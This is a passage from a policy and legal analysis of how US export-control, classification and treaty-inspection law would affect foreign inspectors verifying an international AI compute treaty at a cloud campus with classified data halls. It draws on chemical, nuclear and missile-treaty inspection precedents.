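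An inspector who reads a record of past jobs is not renting a computer. Compute accounting could come closer to renting if the inspectorate used its own account on the provider's system to rerun part of a job. It would be simpler for the operator to rerun that part while the inspector watched and received only an agreed result. The result could still reveal controlled technology, but the provider would not be giving a foreign government the use of its chips.

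### Exceptions for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

The EAR already let some treaty inspectors see controlled technology without a license, under License Exception GOV (eCFR, *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The closest model for an AI inspectorate is paragraph (d), which covers the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

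Paragraph (d) authorizes the release of controlled technology relating to an inspection site, expressly including what foreign members of the team learn by looking at US equipment or facilities and what people tell them. It also covers technology for training the inspectors. It has no general exclusion for Chinese nationals, so it can cover a Chinese OPCW inspector. The United States has already accepted, for this treaty, that a rival's national may see some controlled technology without an individual license.

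The exception has limits that would matter in a data center. It does not cover inspection samples collected in the United States. It allows "600 series" items, which are certain military items controlled under the EAR, to go only to a group of close partners. Confidential business information must stay protected. Nationals of countries in the EAR's terrorism group, which does not include China, need BIS's permission to use certain powerful computers upgraded with parts exported under the exception.

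Nuclear inspectors have a narrower exception. Paragraph (a) lets exporters send commodities and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, for official safeguards use. It does not mention technology, so it covers a US-made camera sent to an inspector but gives no general permission for what the inspector learns inside a US facility. An AI treaty that copied only this paragraph would let inspectors bring in US-made power meters but would not settle whether the operator could explain the readings.

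Neither paragraph covers an AI inspectorate, because each applies only to the organizations it names. Paragraph (c), on cooperating governments, also would not cover a treaty body with broad membership. It counts a civil intergovernmental organization as a cooperating government only if all its members are cooperating governments, and gives the United Nations as an example of one that does not qualify. An inspectorate with China as a member would not qualify for the same reason.

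Paragraph (b) is more promising. It doesn't name the treaty, but it covers some US government programs with foreign governments or international organizations. A US agency can make the export itself if the program is authorized by law and the President controls it by other means. That might cover a government escort who explains a commercial cooling system to an inspector. The operator could qualify as contractor support personnel if she worked under a government employee's direct supervision, but her company would need a contract for that support.

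If the provider made the export in its own name to support an international agreement, paragraph (b)(2)(iii)(B) would impose more conditions. The agreement must be in force. The head of the responsible agency, or a designee, must authorize the provider in writing, list the items and recipients, and state any limits on releasing technology. The provider must also have a government contract to supply the items for that agreement. An ordinary cloud contract probably would not meet that last condition.

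None of these provisions authorizes a provider to disclose classified information. GOV is an exception to EAR licensing, so it cannot authorize the release of ITAR technical data either. The EAR also restricts all license exceptions. For example, according to eCFR, no exception covers certain technology for equipment designed to intercept communications secretly, so an operator in an intelligence hall could not use GOV to explain how such equipment works.

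### The treaty exemption in the arms regulations

The ITAR have their own exemption for government transfers, in eCFR's *§ 126.4 Transfers by or for the United States Government*. A US agency needs no license for a transfer that carries out an activity under a binding international agreement, if the agreement provides for the transfer. A provider can also use the exemption, at an agency's written direction or under the agreement. An AI treaty that expressly allowed inspectors to receive specified technical data could remove the need for a separate license for each visit by an ally.

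That exemption does not extend to Chinese inspectors, whose visits would matter most to a US-China agreement. For barred countries, the State Department's 2025 rule keeps the treaty exemption only for transfers to Russia that support government space cooperation. A September 2026 rule clarified the wording of section 126.1(a), but Mondaq's account does not indicate that it opened the exemption to other treaties.

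Some exemptions also cover visits. Under section 125.5 of eCFR's *Part 125—Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, a provider may disclose classified information orally or visually during a plant visit approved by the appropriate US agency. The provider must follow the NISPOM, stay within what the agency approved and withhold details of how to design or make any defense article. Section 125.4(b)(11) also allows the State Department to exempt repeated transfers under an arrangement that directly implements an international agreement. Both exemptions would suit a program of visits by allied inspectors, but neither is available for a barred country.

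Without an exemption, the provider would have to apply for a license well before the inspectors arrived. An application for classified technical data needs a certificate in which the inspector's government promises not to transfer or misuse the data. ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* (2026) reports that the State Department plans to decide license applications in 50 days where practicable, down from its current target of 60. Even 50 days is too long for an inspection announced a day ahead. The department is also preparing a general license for some transfers to trusted governments, but as described it covers shipments of specified defense articles and may not cover inspections.

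### When an inspector needs two approvals

Under the ITAR, export authorization is separate from the foreign disclosure decision. The exemption in section 126.4 satisfies only the ITAR and does not replace any other government approval (section 126.4(a)(5)). Section 125.3(b) requires anyone disclosing classified technical data under a license to follow the NISPOM as well.

The examples below assume that the Army has classified the chip count in the Secret hall and that the signals model in the Top Secret hall is a defense article.

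| Inspector and activity | Foreign disclosure decision? | Export authorization? |
|---|---|---|
| A British inspector counts chips in a commercial hall | No | No |
| A Chinese inspector reads a drawing there that contains technology controlled for China | No | Yes, under the EAR |
| A British inspector counts chips in the Secret hall | Yes | Probably not, unless the count relates to a defense article |
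| A British inspector learns how the signals model works | Yes | Yes, under the ITAR, but an exemption may replace the license |
| A Chinese inspector learns how the signals model works | Yes | Yes, under the ITAR, with no treaty exemption and a policy of denial |

A written directive from the Department of Defense can exempt a disclosure of technical data from ITAR licensing under section 125.4(b)(1), except for barred countries, and the same directive could record the disclosure decision. The officials who draft it should cite the authority for both the exemption and the disclosure, because an operator whose directive covers only disclosure could satisfy the Army and still violate the ITAR.

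Declassification does not remove the need for export authorization. If the Army declassified a description of how the signals model works, the description could still be technical data. The ITAR would not control it if it were approved for unlimited public release, because it would then be in the public domain. For a simple chip count, it is easier to keep technical data out of the inspector's sight and hearing, so that the visit needs no export authorization whatever the inspector's nationality.

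## How US law has admitted treaty inspectors before, and where it stopped them

The United States has let foreign inspectors into chemical plants, civil nuclear sites and missile bases, and it once let Soviet inspectors monitor a rocket factory in Utah around the clock. Each time, it had to protect secrets close to what the inspectors had come to check.

For chemical weapons, Congress wrote detailed entry rules and let the President refuse inspections, a power the treaty does not contain. For nuclear sites, the United States negotiated a national security exclusion, which is a right in the agreement itself to keep inspectors out on security grounds. At the rocket factory in Magna, the inspectors watched the gate and the fence.

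| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear Additional Protocol | Magna, under the 1987 missile treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter? | International inspectors whom the United States has not rejected | The same, but no nationals of countries that it lists as sponsors of terrorism | Up to 30 Soviet inspectors, at the gate and fence |
| With what notice? | For routine inspections, the government tells the site within six hours of hearing from the inspectorate, or as soon as possible | Usually 24 hours, but two hours for some visits | None day to day, because monitoring was continuous |
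| Under whose escort? | Federal employees, normally including an FBI agent | US government personnel at all times | The Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency |
| What may leave? | Findings, but no samples for analysis abroad | Unclassified information, and environmental samples only if the President approves | Observations of traffic and large cargo |
| Who may refuse? | The site's owner, unless a judge issues a warrant, and the President | The responsible US agency, and the owner unless a judge issues a warrant | Neither government, for the area and vehicles the treaty covered |

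### Entering a chemical plant by consent or warrant

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Its inspectorate, the OPCW, routinely inspects declared military sites and civilian plants. A party can also request a challenge inspection of any other site it suspects. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the treaty's obligations cover chemical weapons anywhere under a country's jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. An AI treaty with similar wording would cover chips that a cloud company owns and an agency rents.

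Congress put the inspection duties into US law with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse, the government needs a warrant.

The warrant rules reflect the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business without consent. They could get one without evidence of a violation, however, if they had chosen the business under a general, neutral plan.

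Routine chemical inspections work in much the same way. A judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government's affidavit shows that the site is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW selected it properly and that the visit will stay within the treaty's limits. For some plants, the selection must be random.

A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show probable cause. This could block a legitimate request. For example, new cooling units on the roof of the Secret hall may give a treaty party a sensible reason to suspect a forbidden training run and request an inspection, but they might not persuade a judge that someone has broken the law. The government must also give the judge the requesting country's evidence or reasons, which that country may not want to reveal if they come from a spy. A treaty that made classified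 halls subject to routine counts would avoid much of this problem, because the government would only have to show that the inspectorate had chosen the hall fairly.

A warrant for a challenge inspection must also specify the equipment and computers that the inspectors may examine. For the Secret hall, "the 400 racks" might be specific enough for counting them, but a warrant to examine the job records would need a more detailed description.

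A warrant would let the inspectors into the hall even if the provider refused to open it, but they would still need a foreign disclosure decision before seeing any classified information, including the Army's.

The Senate's version of the chemical weapons bill, in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right for the Convention's purposes as a condition of a federal contract. Congress enacted that text the following year. If Congress put the same clause in an AI statute, the Army could not make consent to inspection a condition of its cloud contract, and a provider could take the contract and still insist on a warrant.

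### Escorts, samples and penalties

The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany each OPCW team in the United States. In 2000, Congress exempted visits to the plants that destroyed US chemical weapons, presumably because inspectors worked there continuously and posting an agent permanently was impractical. The Code also bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors, probably because companies feared that a treaty visit would turn into a regulatory inspection. A cloud provider might want competition or tax officials excluded in the same way.

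At a US government facility, contractor staff may join the escorts if a federal employee leads the group. This would allow the operator of the Secret hall, who knows the equipment better than any official, to help escort inspectors. But it is unclear whether a hall that the Army rents in a company's building would count as a government facility.

The President can object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection. He must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has taken part in terrorism, has committed a serious crime or would endanger national security or the economy. The United States can therefore keep out a suspected spy without refusing the inspection.

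Inspectors can examine records and files that bear on compliance, but not research, pricing or personnel data unless the Convention requires it. A provider could plausibly call a training log research data, so an AI treaty would have to name such logs if inspectors needed them for compute accounting.

Chemical weapons inspectors may not send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Amy Smithson, a chemical weapons specialist, argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that inspectors would rarely need outside analysis because they carry their own equipment, but that when they did, a certified laboratory might be crucial to establishing whether a country had cheated. A similar rule for AI would keep copied logs and code in the United States, so the inspectorate would need a computing site there that it trusted to rerun part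 of a job.

It is a crime to willfully refuse, delay or disrupt an authorized inspection. The 1998 Act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison. The fine would matter little to a large cloud company, but its staff would take a possible prison term seriously.

A similar offense in an AI statute could expose the operator to prosecution for keeping inspectors out of the hall, even though the NISPOM forbids her to open it without the Army's authorization. A court would probably not treat obeying the Army as willful obstruction, but she should not have to rely on that. The statute should protect staff who follow a written government instruction to refuse entry.

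The Act also makes the US government liable when an inspector takes or reveals a company's trade secrets. If the company produces enough initial evidence of the loss, the government has to disprove the claim. Critics thought this would encourage unfounded claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). Such protection could still make it easier for a cloud provider to consent to revealing its cooling design and network layout.

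### The President's power to refuse a chemical inspection

Section 6727 of the U.S. Code lets the President deny a request to inspect any US facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The section does not require him to find that harm is likely or to give reasons, and it covers commercial plants as well as military ones.

The Convention contains no right to refuse an inspection, so critics argued that using the power could put the United States in breach, the Congressional Research Service reported. They also thought that other countries would pass similar laws even if no President ever used the power. Before the Act passed, Smithson warned that the exception would lead other countries to turn down American requests for challenge inspections. She thought it was unnecessary because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already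 accepted the Convention's protections for secrets.

Supporters of strong safeguards, including one senator in the 1997 Senate debate (GovInfo), wanted the law to protect US sites as fully as possible. The senator also argued for rejecting inspectors from countries such as Iran. These arguments support caution in general, but they don't show why the President needs the power to close a whole site to inspectors. A better defense is that the President has constitutional authority over classified information, so Congress may only have written down a power he would have claimed anyway. That section of the law begins "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", which suggests that he should not use the power to hide a violation.

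The critics are right that a US statute cannot release the United States from a promise to other countries. If the President refused an inspection that the Convention required, he could be acting within US law while putting the country in breach of the treaty. His authority over secrets is a good reason to cover particular equipment, but a weaker reason to close an entire plant to inspectors.

No President is publicly known to have used the power. This is only limited evidence that the power does no harm, because the annual report to Congress must give the number of inspections but need not list refusals. The hardest case, a challenge inspection, also seems never to have arisen, since no country is known to have requested one anywhere. After a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the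 Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

### The nuclear exclusion and the 2006 statute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly developing them. The United States, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, does not have to accept these inspections, but since 1967 it has offered to open its civil sites to them. It did so partly to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their companies at a disadvantage. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons program, IAEA members agreed on broader access rights in a model Additional Protocol. The United States signed its own version in 1998, which took effect in 2009.

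That version lets the United States exclude any activity of direct national security significance, along with the associated places and information. The United States has "sole discretion" over what to exclude, according to the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). It planned to declare only unclassified activities that it could give the IAEA enough access to verify. An excluded site therefore does not normally appear in the declaration. If an AI treaty worked this way, the inspectors on the hypothetical campus might never learn from the declaration that the Secret hall contained 28,800 chips.

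Congress went further in the 2006 law that implements the protocol. Section 8161, in the U.S. Code, forbids the United States to declare to the IAEA, or let it inspect under the protocol, any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance. Officials still have to decide which sites meet that description. The section does not mention the CIA, so keeping inspectors out of a hall that only the CIA used would depend on the protocol's own exclusion.

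Under this section, the Act also provides no authority to give the IAEA classified information or Restricted Data. An official who wanted to share a classified fact would need authority from somewhere else, such as the foreign disclosure rules, though the section does not create a new offense. Copying this wording into an AI statute would not help an inspector who needed a classified chip count.

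Section 8162 of the U.S. Code requires US government personnel to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. It also requires the President to have the inspected sites assessed for security weaknesses at least every five years. Inspectors may not be nationals of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. China is not on that list, so a Chinese inspector could in principle enter, although the United States has three months to reject anyone the IAEA proposes.

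The President must also send Congress the list of sites at least 60 days before giving it to the IAEA, and must give the same notice before adding or removing a site. He must certify that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined it. This makes the agencies settle their disagreements before an inspector arrives. The notice period would be slow for cloud computing, however, because a new data hall could run for two months before the United States declared it.

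The notice periods are much shorter. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If its inspectors are already visiting a site, they can ask to see another part of it on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

At sites that do both civil and secret work, the United States can admit inspectors to the unclassified part while protecting the rest, for example by covering equipment and logging off computers. A cloud campus with commercial and classified halls is similar. The protocol also lets inspectors communicate freely with their headquarters, including by satellite, but in a classified hall they would probably have to step outside to do so.

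Environmental sampling needs special approval because tiny traces of nuclear material can reveal past work. The President must first report to Congress that the sampling will not expose security information. The President must also report that it is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to find secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons, so setting a good example does not count as a reason.

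That condition fits the protocol's purpose, which was never to limit US nuclear weapons. The IAEA accepts that the United States keeps undeclared nuclear material, so an exclusion does little to weaken the protocol. It would do more damage to an AI treaty that limited American training runs, because a violation could take place in the excluded data halls.

### How a contractor's notice can lead to an exclusion

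The Defense Department needs to know when a contractor's work falls under the nuclear protocol, and section 204.470 of its procurement rules (DFARS) covers this. Under the 2024 text of *National security exclusion*, a contractor starts the process by notifying the department's program manager that it must report some of its activities. A contracting officer should check the current numbering before using the rule as a model.

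The program manager can then either assess whether and how the IAEA could have access, or send the treaty office of the relevant service or agency a written justification for keeping the inspectors out. The rule covers past activities as well as current ones.

If an AI treaty required providers to report large groups of AI chips, the provider would tell the Army's program manager about the 28,800 chips in the Secret hall. The manager might decide that covers and a fixed route would make a count safe, or might explain in writing why no precautions would. Either way, someone who knew what the hall was for would make the first decision, and the provider would not have to guess which facts the Army considered secret.

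The rule gives a program manager little reason to choose access. The manager may be blamed if a secret leaks, while the harm from a weaker treaty falls on other people. The rule also lets the manager justify an exclusion without first assessing access. A version for AI should require that assessment in every case, set a deadline for it, and let the treaty office reject a poor justification. If several agencies shared a hall, the rule should also name one official to settle disagreements among their program managers.

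### Soviet inspectors at a Utah rocket plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of US and Soviet ground-launched missiles. The United States wanted to monitor a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, so in return the treaty let Soviet inspectors monitor Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987. It became the only US defense plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists.

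Hercules was still making other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The company built a nine-foot double fence around the 185-acre area, and the United States added a single exit road for any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors could watch all the traffic leaving, patrol the fence and inspect vehicles carrying cargo above a set size. They had no general right to enter the workshops.

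The first 22 inspectors arrived in July 1988 and could stay for up to 13 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*. Before they came, every employee at the plant received training on the treaty and security. American escorts accompanied the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more," the US agency's director said.

According to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*, the Soviet Union supplied its own monitoring building, and US officials inspected it at the airport before letting it onto the site. The inspectors later used closed-circuit television and switches on the gates. They could also have installed a machine to see inside cargo, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, but chose not to.

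Magna was only one of the places the treaty opened to inspection. The treaty covered 26 US facilities in America and western Europe and 126 Soviet sites, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Visits by rival inspectors to US military sites became fairly routine. A later tally, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 452 inspections by US teams and 270 foreign teams escorted at American sites, not counting the continuous monitoring.

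### What happened to New START inspections

The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range nuclear weapons, and New START replaced it in 2011. New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Both used all 18 in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) escorted the Russian teams at US strategic sites, as DTRA's *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate* describes.

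The treaty counted the warheads on a deployed missile by its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Inspectors could look at a missile and check the number against the declaration. The host could cover each cone to hide its design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Much of what the United States wanted to protect was inside the cones, so it could let inspectors count them without exposing it.

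The two countries suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, well before the treaty expired. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear threats. Russia had closed its sites to inspectors that August. It argued that flight bans and problems with visas and payments prevented its own teams from inspecting US sites, according to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026).

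In January 2023, the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023). In February, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, although Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. Without inspections, the United States could not establish whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to a US report described in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*.

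New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no binding replacement (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). No treaty now gives Russian inspectors a right to count US strategic weapons. Inspections under New START had never resumed before it expired (TRT World, *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*, 2026). Negotiators had discussed keeping the limits informally, but it was unclear whether that would include any verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Six months after the expiry, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), reported that the two countries were not holding talks on a replacement.

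### What would carry over to a cloud campus

The rack count is the part of an AI inspection that most resembles a missile inspection, because a rack is large, it stays in one place, and the host can cover its labels without hiding it. At Votkinsk, inspectors could choose a missile canister at random and have it opened, up to eight times a year. AI inspectors could similarly choose 20 of the 400 racks in the Secret hall at random and ask the host team to open them. If 40 of the 400 racks held more chips than the provider had declared, the sample would include at least one of them about 88 percent of the time.

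Watching the exit would be less effective than it was at Magna. Inspectors there could ignore most vehicles because they were too small to hold a missile stage. A camera outside the Secret hall could record a whole rack leaving, but not a few chips carried out in a backpack. Someone would have to search bags and parts deliveries, and in a classified hall that person would probably have to be a cleared American. Seals on the racks could help by showing whether anyone had removed chips between visits.

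Neither method would reveal what the chips were doing. A factory that makes banned missiles eventually has to send something large through its gate, but a forbidden training run produces a file, which could leave on a small drive or through a classified network. The missile precedent would be a good guide for a treaty that limited only the number of chips, but inspectors would also need job records if the treaty limited training runs.

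The chemical precedent is more useful for records because a chemical plant, like a data center, can do lawful or forbidden work with much of the same equipment. Inspectors can examine a plant's documents as well as its buildings. Similar rules could govern inspections of a provider's commercial halls, with consent or a warrant, exclusions for irrelevant business data and compensation for lost trade secrets. In the classified halls, those rules would let inspectors enter over the company's objection but would not authorize them to read the records.

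Several safeguards work regardless of what the inspectors are counting. A US official can accompany them at all times, the government can reject individual inspectors, and American technicians can examine foreign equipment before it enters the site. The procurement rule's requirement that contractors notify the program manager early would also work for chips.

In the New START dispute, Russia complained that its inspectors could not fly to the United States, get transit visas or pay for services, even though their legal rights were still in force. A treaty with China should therefore guarantee visas, flights and payments for inspectors, and protect those arrangements from later sanctions.

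## Deciding which halls to exclude, separate or open

A government that joins an AI treaty has five choices for each classified hall. It can exclude the hall, declare the hall's size but bar entry, or move the classified work to a separate site so inspectors have free access to the rest of the campus. It can also admit foreign inspectors under limits, or send substitutes, such as cleared American auditors or nationals of a third country. The best choice depends mainly on what the treaty limits and how much forbidden work the hall could do.

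### What exclusion would hide

Excluding both classified halls on the hypothetical campus would close 450 of its 1,750 racks to inspectors. The 32,400 chips in those 450 racks could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets thresholds far below that figure. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23, and would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. The draft estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, which implies 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, the same rate assumed for the campus. Scher and colleagues call the settings behind that estimate realistic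 but optimistic.

The table compares the two halls' combined capacity with these limits, two existing legal thresholds and three AI models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B come from the draft, and the figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute.

| Threshold or model | Operations | Times the halls could perform this in 90 days | Time to perform it once |
|---|---|---|---|
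| Draft treaty: approval needed | 10^22 | 25,000 | 5 minutes |
| Draft treaty: limit on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 2,500 | 51 minutes |
| Draft treaty: limit on training | 10^24 | 250 | 8.6 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 84 | 26 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 50 | 43 hours |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 25 | 3.6 days |
| January 2025 US export control on model weights | 10^26 | 2.5 | 36 days |
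| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 0.5 | 179 days |

The excluded halls could therefore exceed the draft's main limit in less than nine hours, but they would need about six months to match the computation used to train Grok 4, which came out in 2025. The combined figure overstates what a single training run could use, because the two halls are on separate networks. The Secret hall alone could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and the Top Secret hall about 2.8 × 10^25.

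The same arithmetic gives the number of chips a treaty could safely exclude. If the treaty had to prevent a 90-day run of 10^24 operations, each side could exclude about 128 chips, less than two racks. A limit of 10^25 would allow about 1,286 chips, and a limit of 10^26 about 12,860. If a violator could run the chips for a year, each allowance would fall to about a quarter.

### What the main proposals say about classified computing

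The draft treaty does not exempt classified halls. Article V(1) covers every group of chips in a party's territory with more computing power than 16 H100s, so it would cover a single 72-chip rack. Article VII(5) allows lighter checks at sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The commentary on that article says that militaries and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", but that the parties must still verify that these sites are not used for dangerous AI work. It adds that other countries may see the lighter checks as unfair.

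Article VII(5) does not specify a minimum level of access or how sensitive a site must be to qualify. Article VII(3) is much stricter. If the treaty's technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance about some chips, their owner must switch them off and let inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stay off. An agency that refused every check could therefore lose the use of its hall.

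*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also plans for secret uses of AI. It assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that treaties may have to govern even those uses in detail (page 8), and it focuses on methods that could work in the most sensitive cases (page 102). But it prefers checks built into hardware to checks by people, because people would learn too much (page 103). That is a reason to keep inspectors out of classified halls, but the hardware checks are not ready. According to a summary on page 9, nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, though five years of serious effort could make it possible.

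Baker and colleagues give restrictions on advanced models specialized for military purposes as an example of a possible treaty rule (section 2.1). They caution that small-scale AI may be enough for many narrow military uses, and that their methods do not necessarily cover small-scale computing. In their framework, a violator would choose the place with the lowest chance of detection, so careful checks in the commercial halls do little to deter someone who can use a closed Secret hall.

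Two of the proposals include separating AI computing from other sensitive or unrelated work. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites "when possible" among their best practices (page 140). The draft treaty calls for parties to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers (Article V(1)(a)). This separation would make the chips easier to monitor, but it would not separate a Secret AI hall from a commercial one.

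*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets. It notes that US drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing such secrets. Depending on the cutoff, a rule covering only the largest clusters could exempt the Top Secret hall because of its size, so no one would have to decide whether its secrecy justified an exemption.

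### Legal barriers under each option

The choices avoid different legal barriers. The table assumes that the treaty permits each option and that any inspector or auditor only counts chips.

| Choice | Barriers it avoids | Barriers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the hall | Rules on disclosure, visits, accreditation and exports | None at the hall |
| Declare its size but bar entry | Rules on visits and accreditation, and usually export law | Permission to disclose the number, or its declassification |
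| Move classified work to a separate site | Most secrecy rules on the original campus | Export law on the original campus, and whatever applies to the option chosen for the new site |
| Admit foreign inspectors under limits | None completely, though covers can reduce what needs approval | Disclosure approval, contract changes and the room's accreditation, and sometimes export authorization |
| Send cleared American auditors | Foreign disclosure and export rules during the count | Need-to-know, the agency's consent, and permission to disclose the result |
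| Send third-country inspectors | The strictest export limits, if their country is not barred | The other barriers to foreign inspectors |

### Excluding a hall

The best argument for excluding a hall is that the two sides can reach an agreement sooner and no secrets are exposed. The US government would not have to decide what a Chinese inspector may see, and the operator could refuse entry without putting the United States in breach of the treaty. The nuclear exclusion is a precedent. Exclusion is most reasonable when the hall is too small to exceed the treaty's limit, or when the treaty governs something else, such as which models companies may sell to the public.

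A rival could not tell whether an excluded hall was training a forbidden model, or even how many chips it held. It would also worry that the hall might grow. If classification is enough to keep inspectors out, a government can shield a training run from inspectors by putting it under a classified contract. The agency may have a good reason to classify the work, but the inspectorate cannot check that reason.

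To help with this, the treaty could let each party exclude only a fixed number of chips and require it to open any others to inspection or shut them down. Enforcing the limit would require some evidence of how many chips the excluded halls held, so a party could not keep everything about those halls secret.

### Declaring the size but barring entry

A declaration gives the other side a number to compare with other evidence, and it reveals less than job records would. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns large groups of chips less sensitive than declarations of what the chips are doing, because declarations of use would contain model weights and algorithms (section 3.2). They acknowledge that an adversary could use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but point out that a similar danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other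 where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The draft treaty would require each party to register the location, type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them, and to update the register at least every 90 days (Article V(5)). The United States would probably want to declare less for its classified halls, perhaps only the combined total of 32,400 chips, because a list of serial numbers may itself be secret.

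Inspectors could partly check that total without entering either hall. For example, if the manufacturers' sales records show that 126,000 chips went to the campus and inspectors count 93,600 in the open halls, the closed halls should hold 32,400. Scher and colleagues think that even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point (Appendix D). They suggest that international inspectors could check samples of the sales data, which would reveal less than handing over all the records.

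This subtraction would miss chips that reached the halls by another route, and it would wrongly count chips that had left the campus. It could also fail if the agency classified the purchase records. Even a perfect count would show only how much computing was available. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the declaration would help show that there were no undeclared clusters, but it would not rule out undeclared uses of the declared ones. The declaration would therefore suit a treaty that limited the number of chips much better than one that limited training.

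### Moving classified work to a separate site

If the classified halls were at another site, inspectors could walk around the original campus with much less risk of seeing a secret. The campus electricity bill could no longer reveal how busy an intelligence agency was, and the host could no longer hide chips by moving them from the commercial halls into classified halls next door. The arms control treaty START I is a precedent. Scher and colleagues note that it made monitoring easier by banning long-range missiles from sites with space-launch facilities.

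Separation would also help a country that relied on satellites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a site with all 32,400 chips would be hard to hide. If each chip drew 700 watts, as an H100 does, the chips would use about 23 megawatts before cooling. At a separate site, an analyst could compare the size of the electrical equipment with the declared number of chips. On the mixed campus, that equipment might also supply the commercial halls, so the analyst would learn little about the classified ones from the comparison.

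Moving existing halls would be expensive and slow. The agency would need newly approved rooms before it could shut the old ones, and intelligence accreditation alone can take more than a year. Under the draft treaty, the United States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, get the technical body's approval and let inspectors watch the transfer (Article V(6)). Separating halls that have not been built yet is much easier. Some providers may already keep their classified regions apart and would then have little to move.

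Separation gives inspectors better access to 93,600 chips, but they still wouldn't know what the other 32,400, at the new site, are doing. A rival would still have to decide whether to trust that site, and the United States would still have to exclude it, declare its size or let someone in. Separation is best treated as preparation for one of those choices.

### Admitting foreign inspectors under limits

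Of the five options, this one gives a rival the most direct evidence, because its own inspectors can choose which racks to examine and notice anything that does not match the declaration. It would work best for counting the 400 racks in the Secret hall, with screens and labels covered. But almost every legal barrier discussed so far applies, and some apply separately to each agency in the hall.

Records of the chips' work are harder to inspect. Under Article IV(2) of the draft treaty, US and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve in writing any run above 10^22 operations. The technical body's staff would get supervised access to the code and data, but inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The commentary lists classified data among the things these precautions should protect. At the assumed rate, the Secret hall would reach 10^22 operations in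 about six minutes, so an agency could do almost no substantial training there without showing foreign officials what it was training on.

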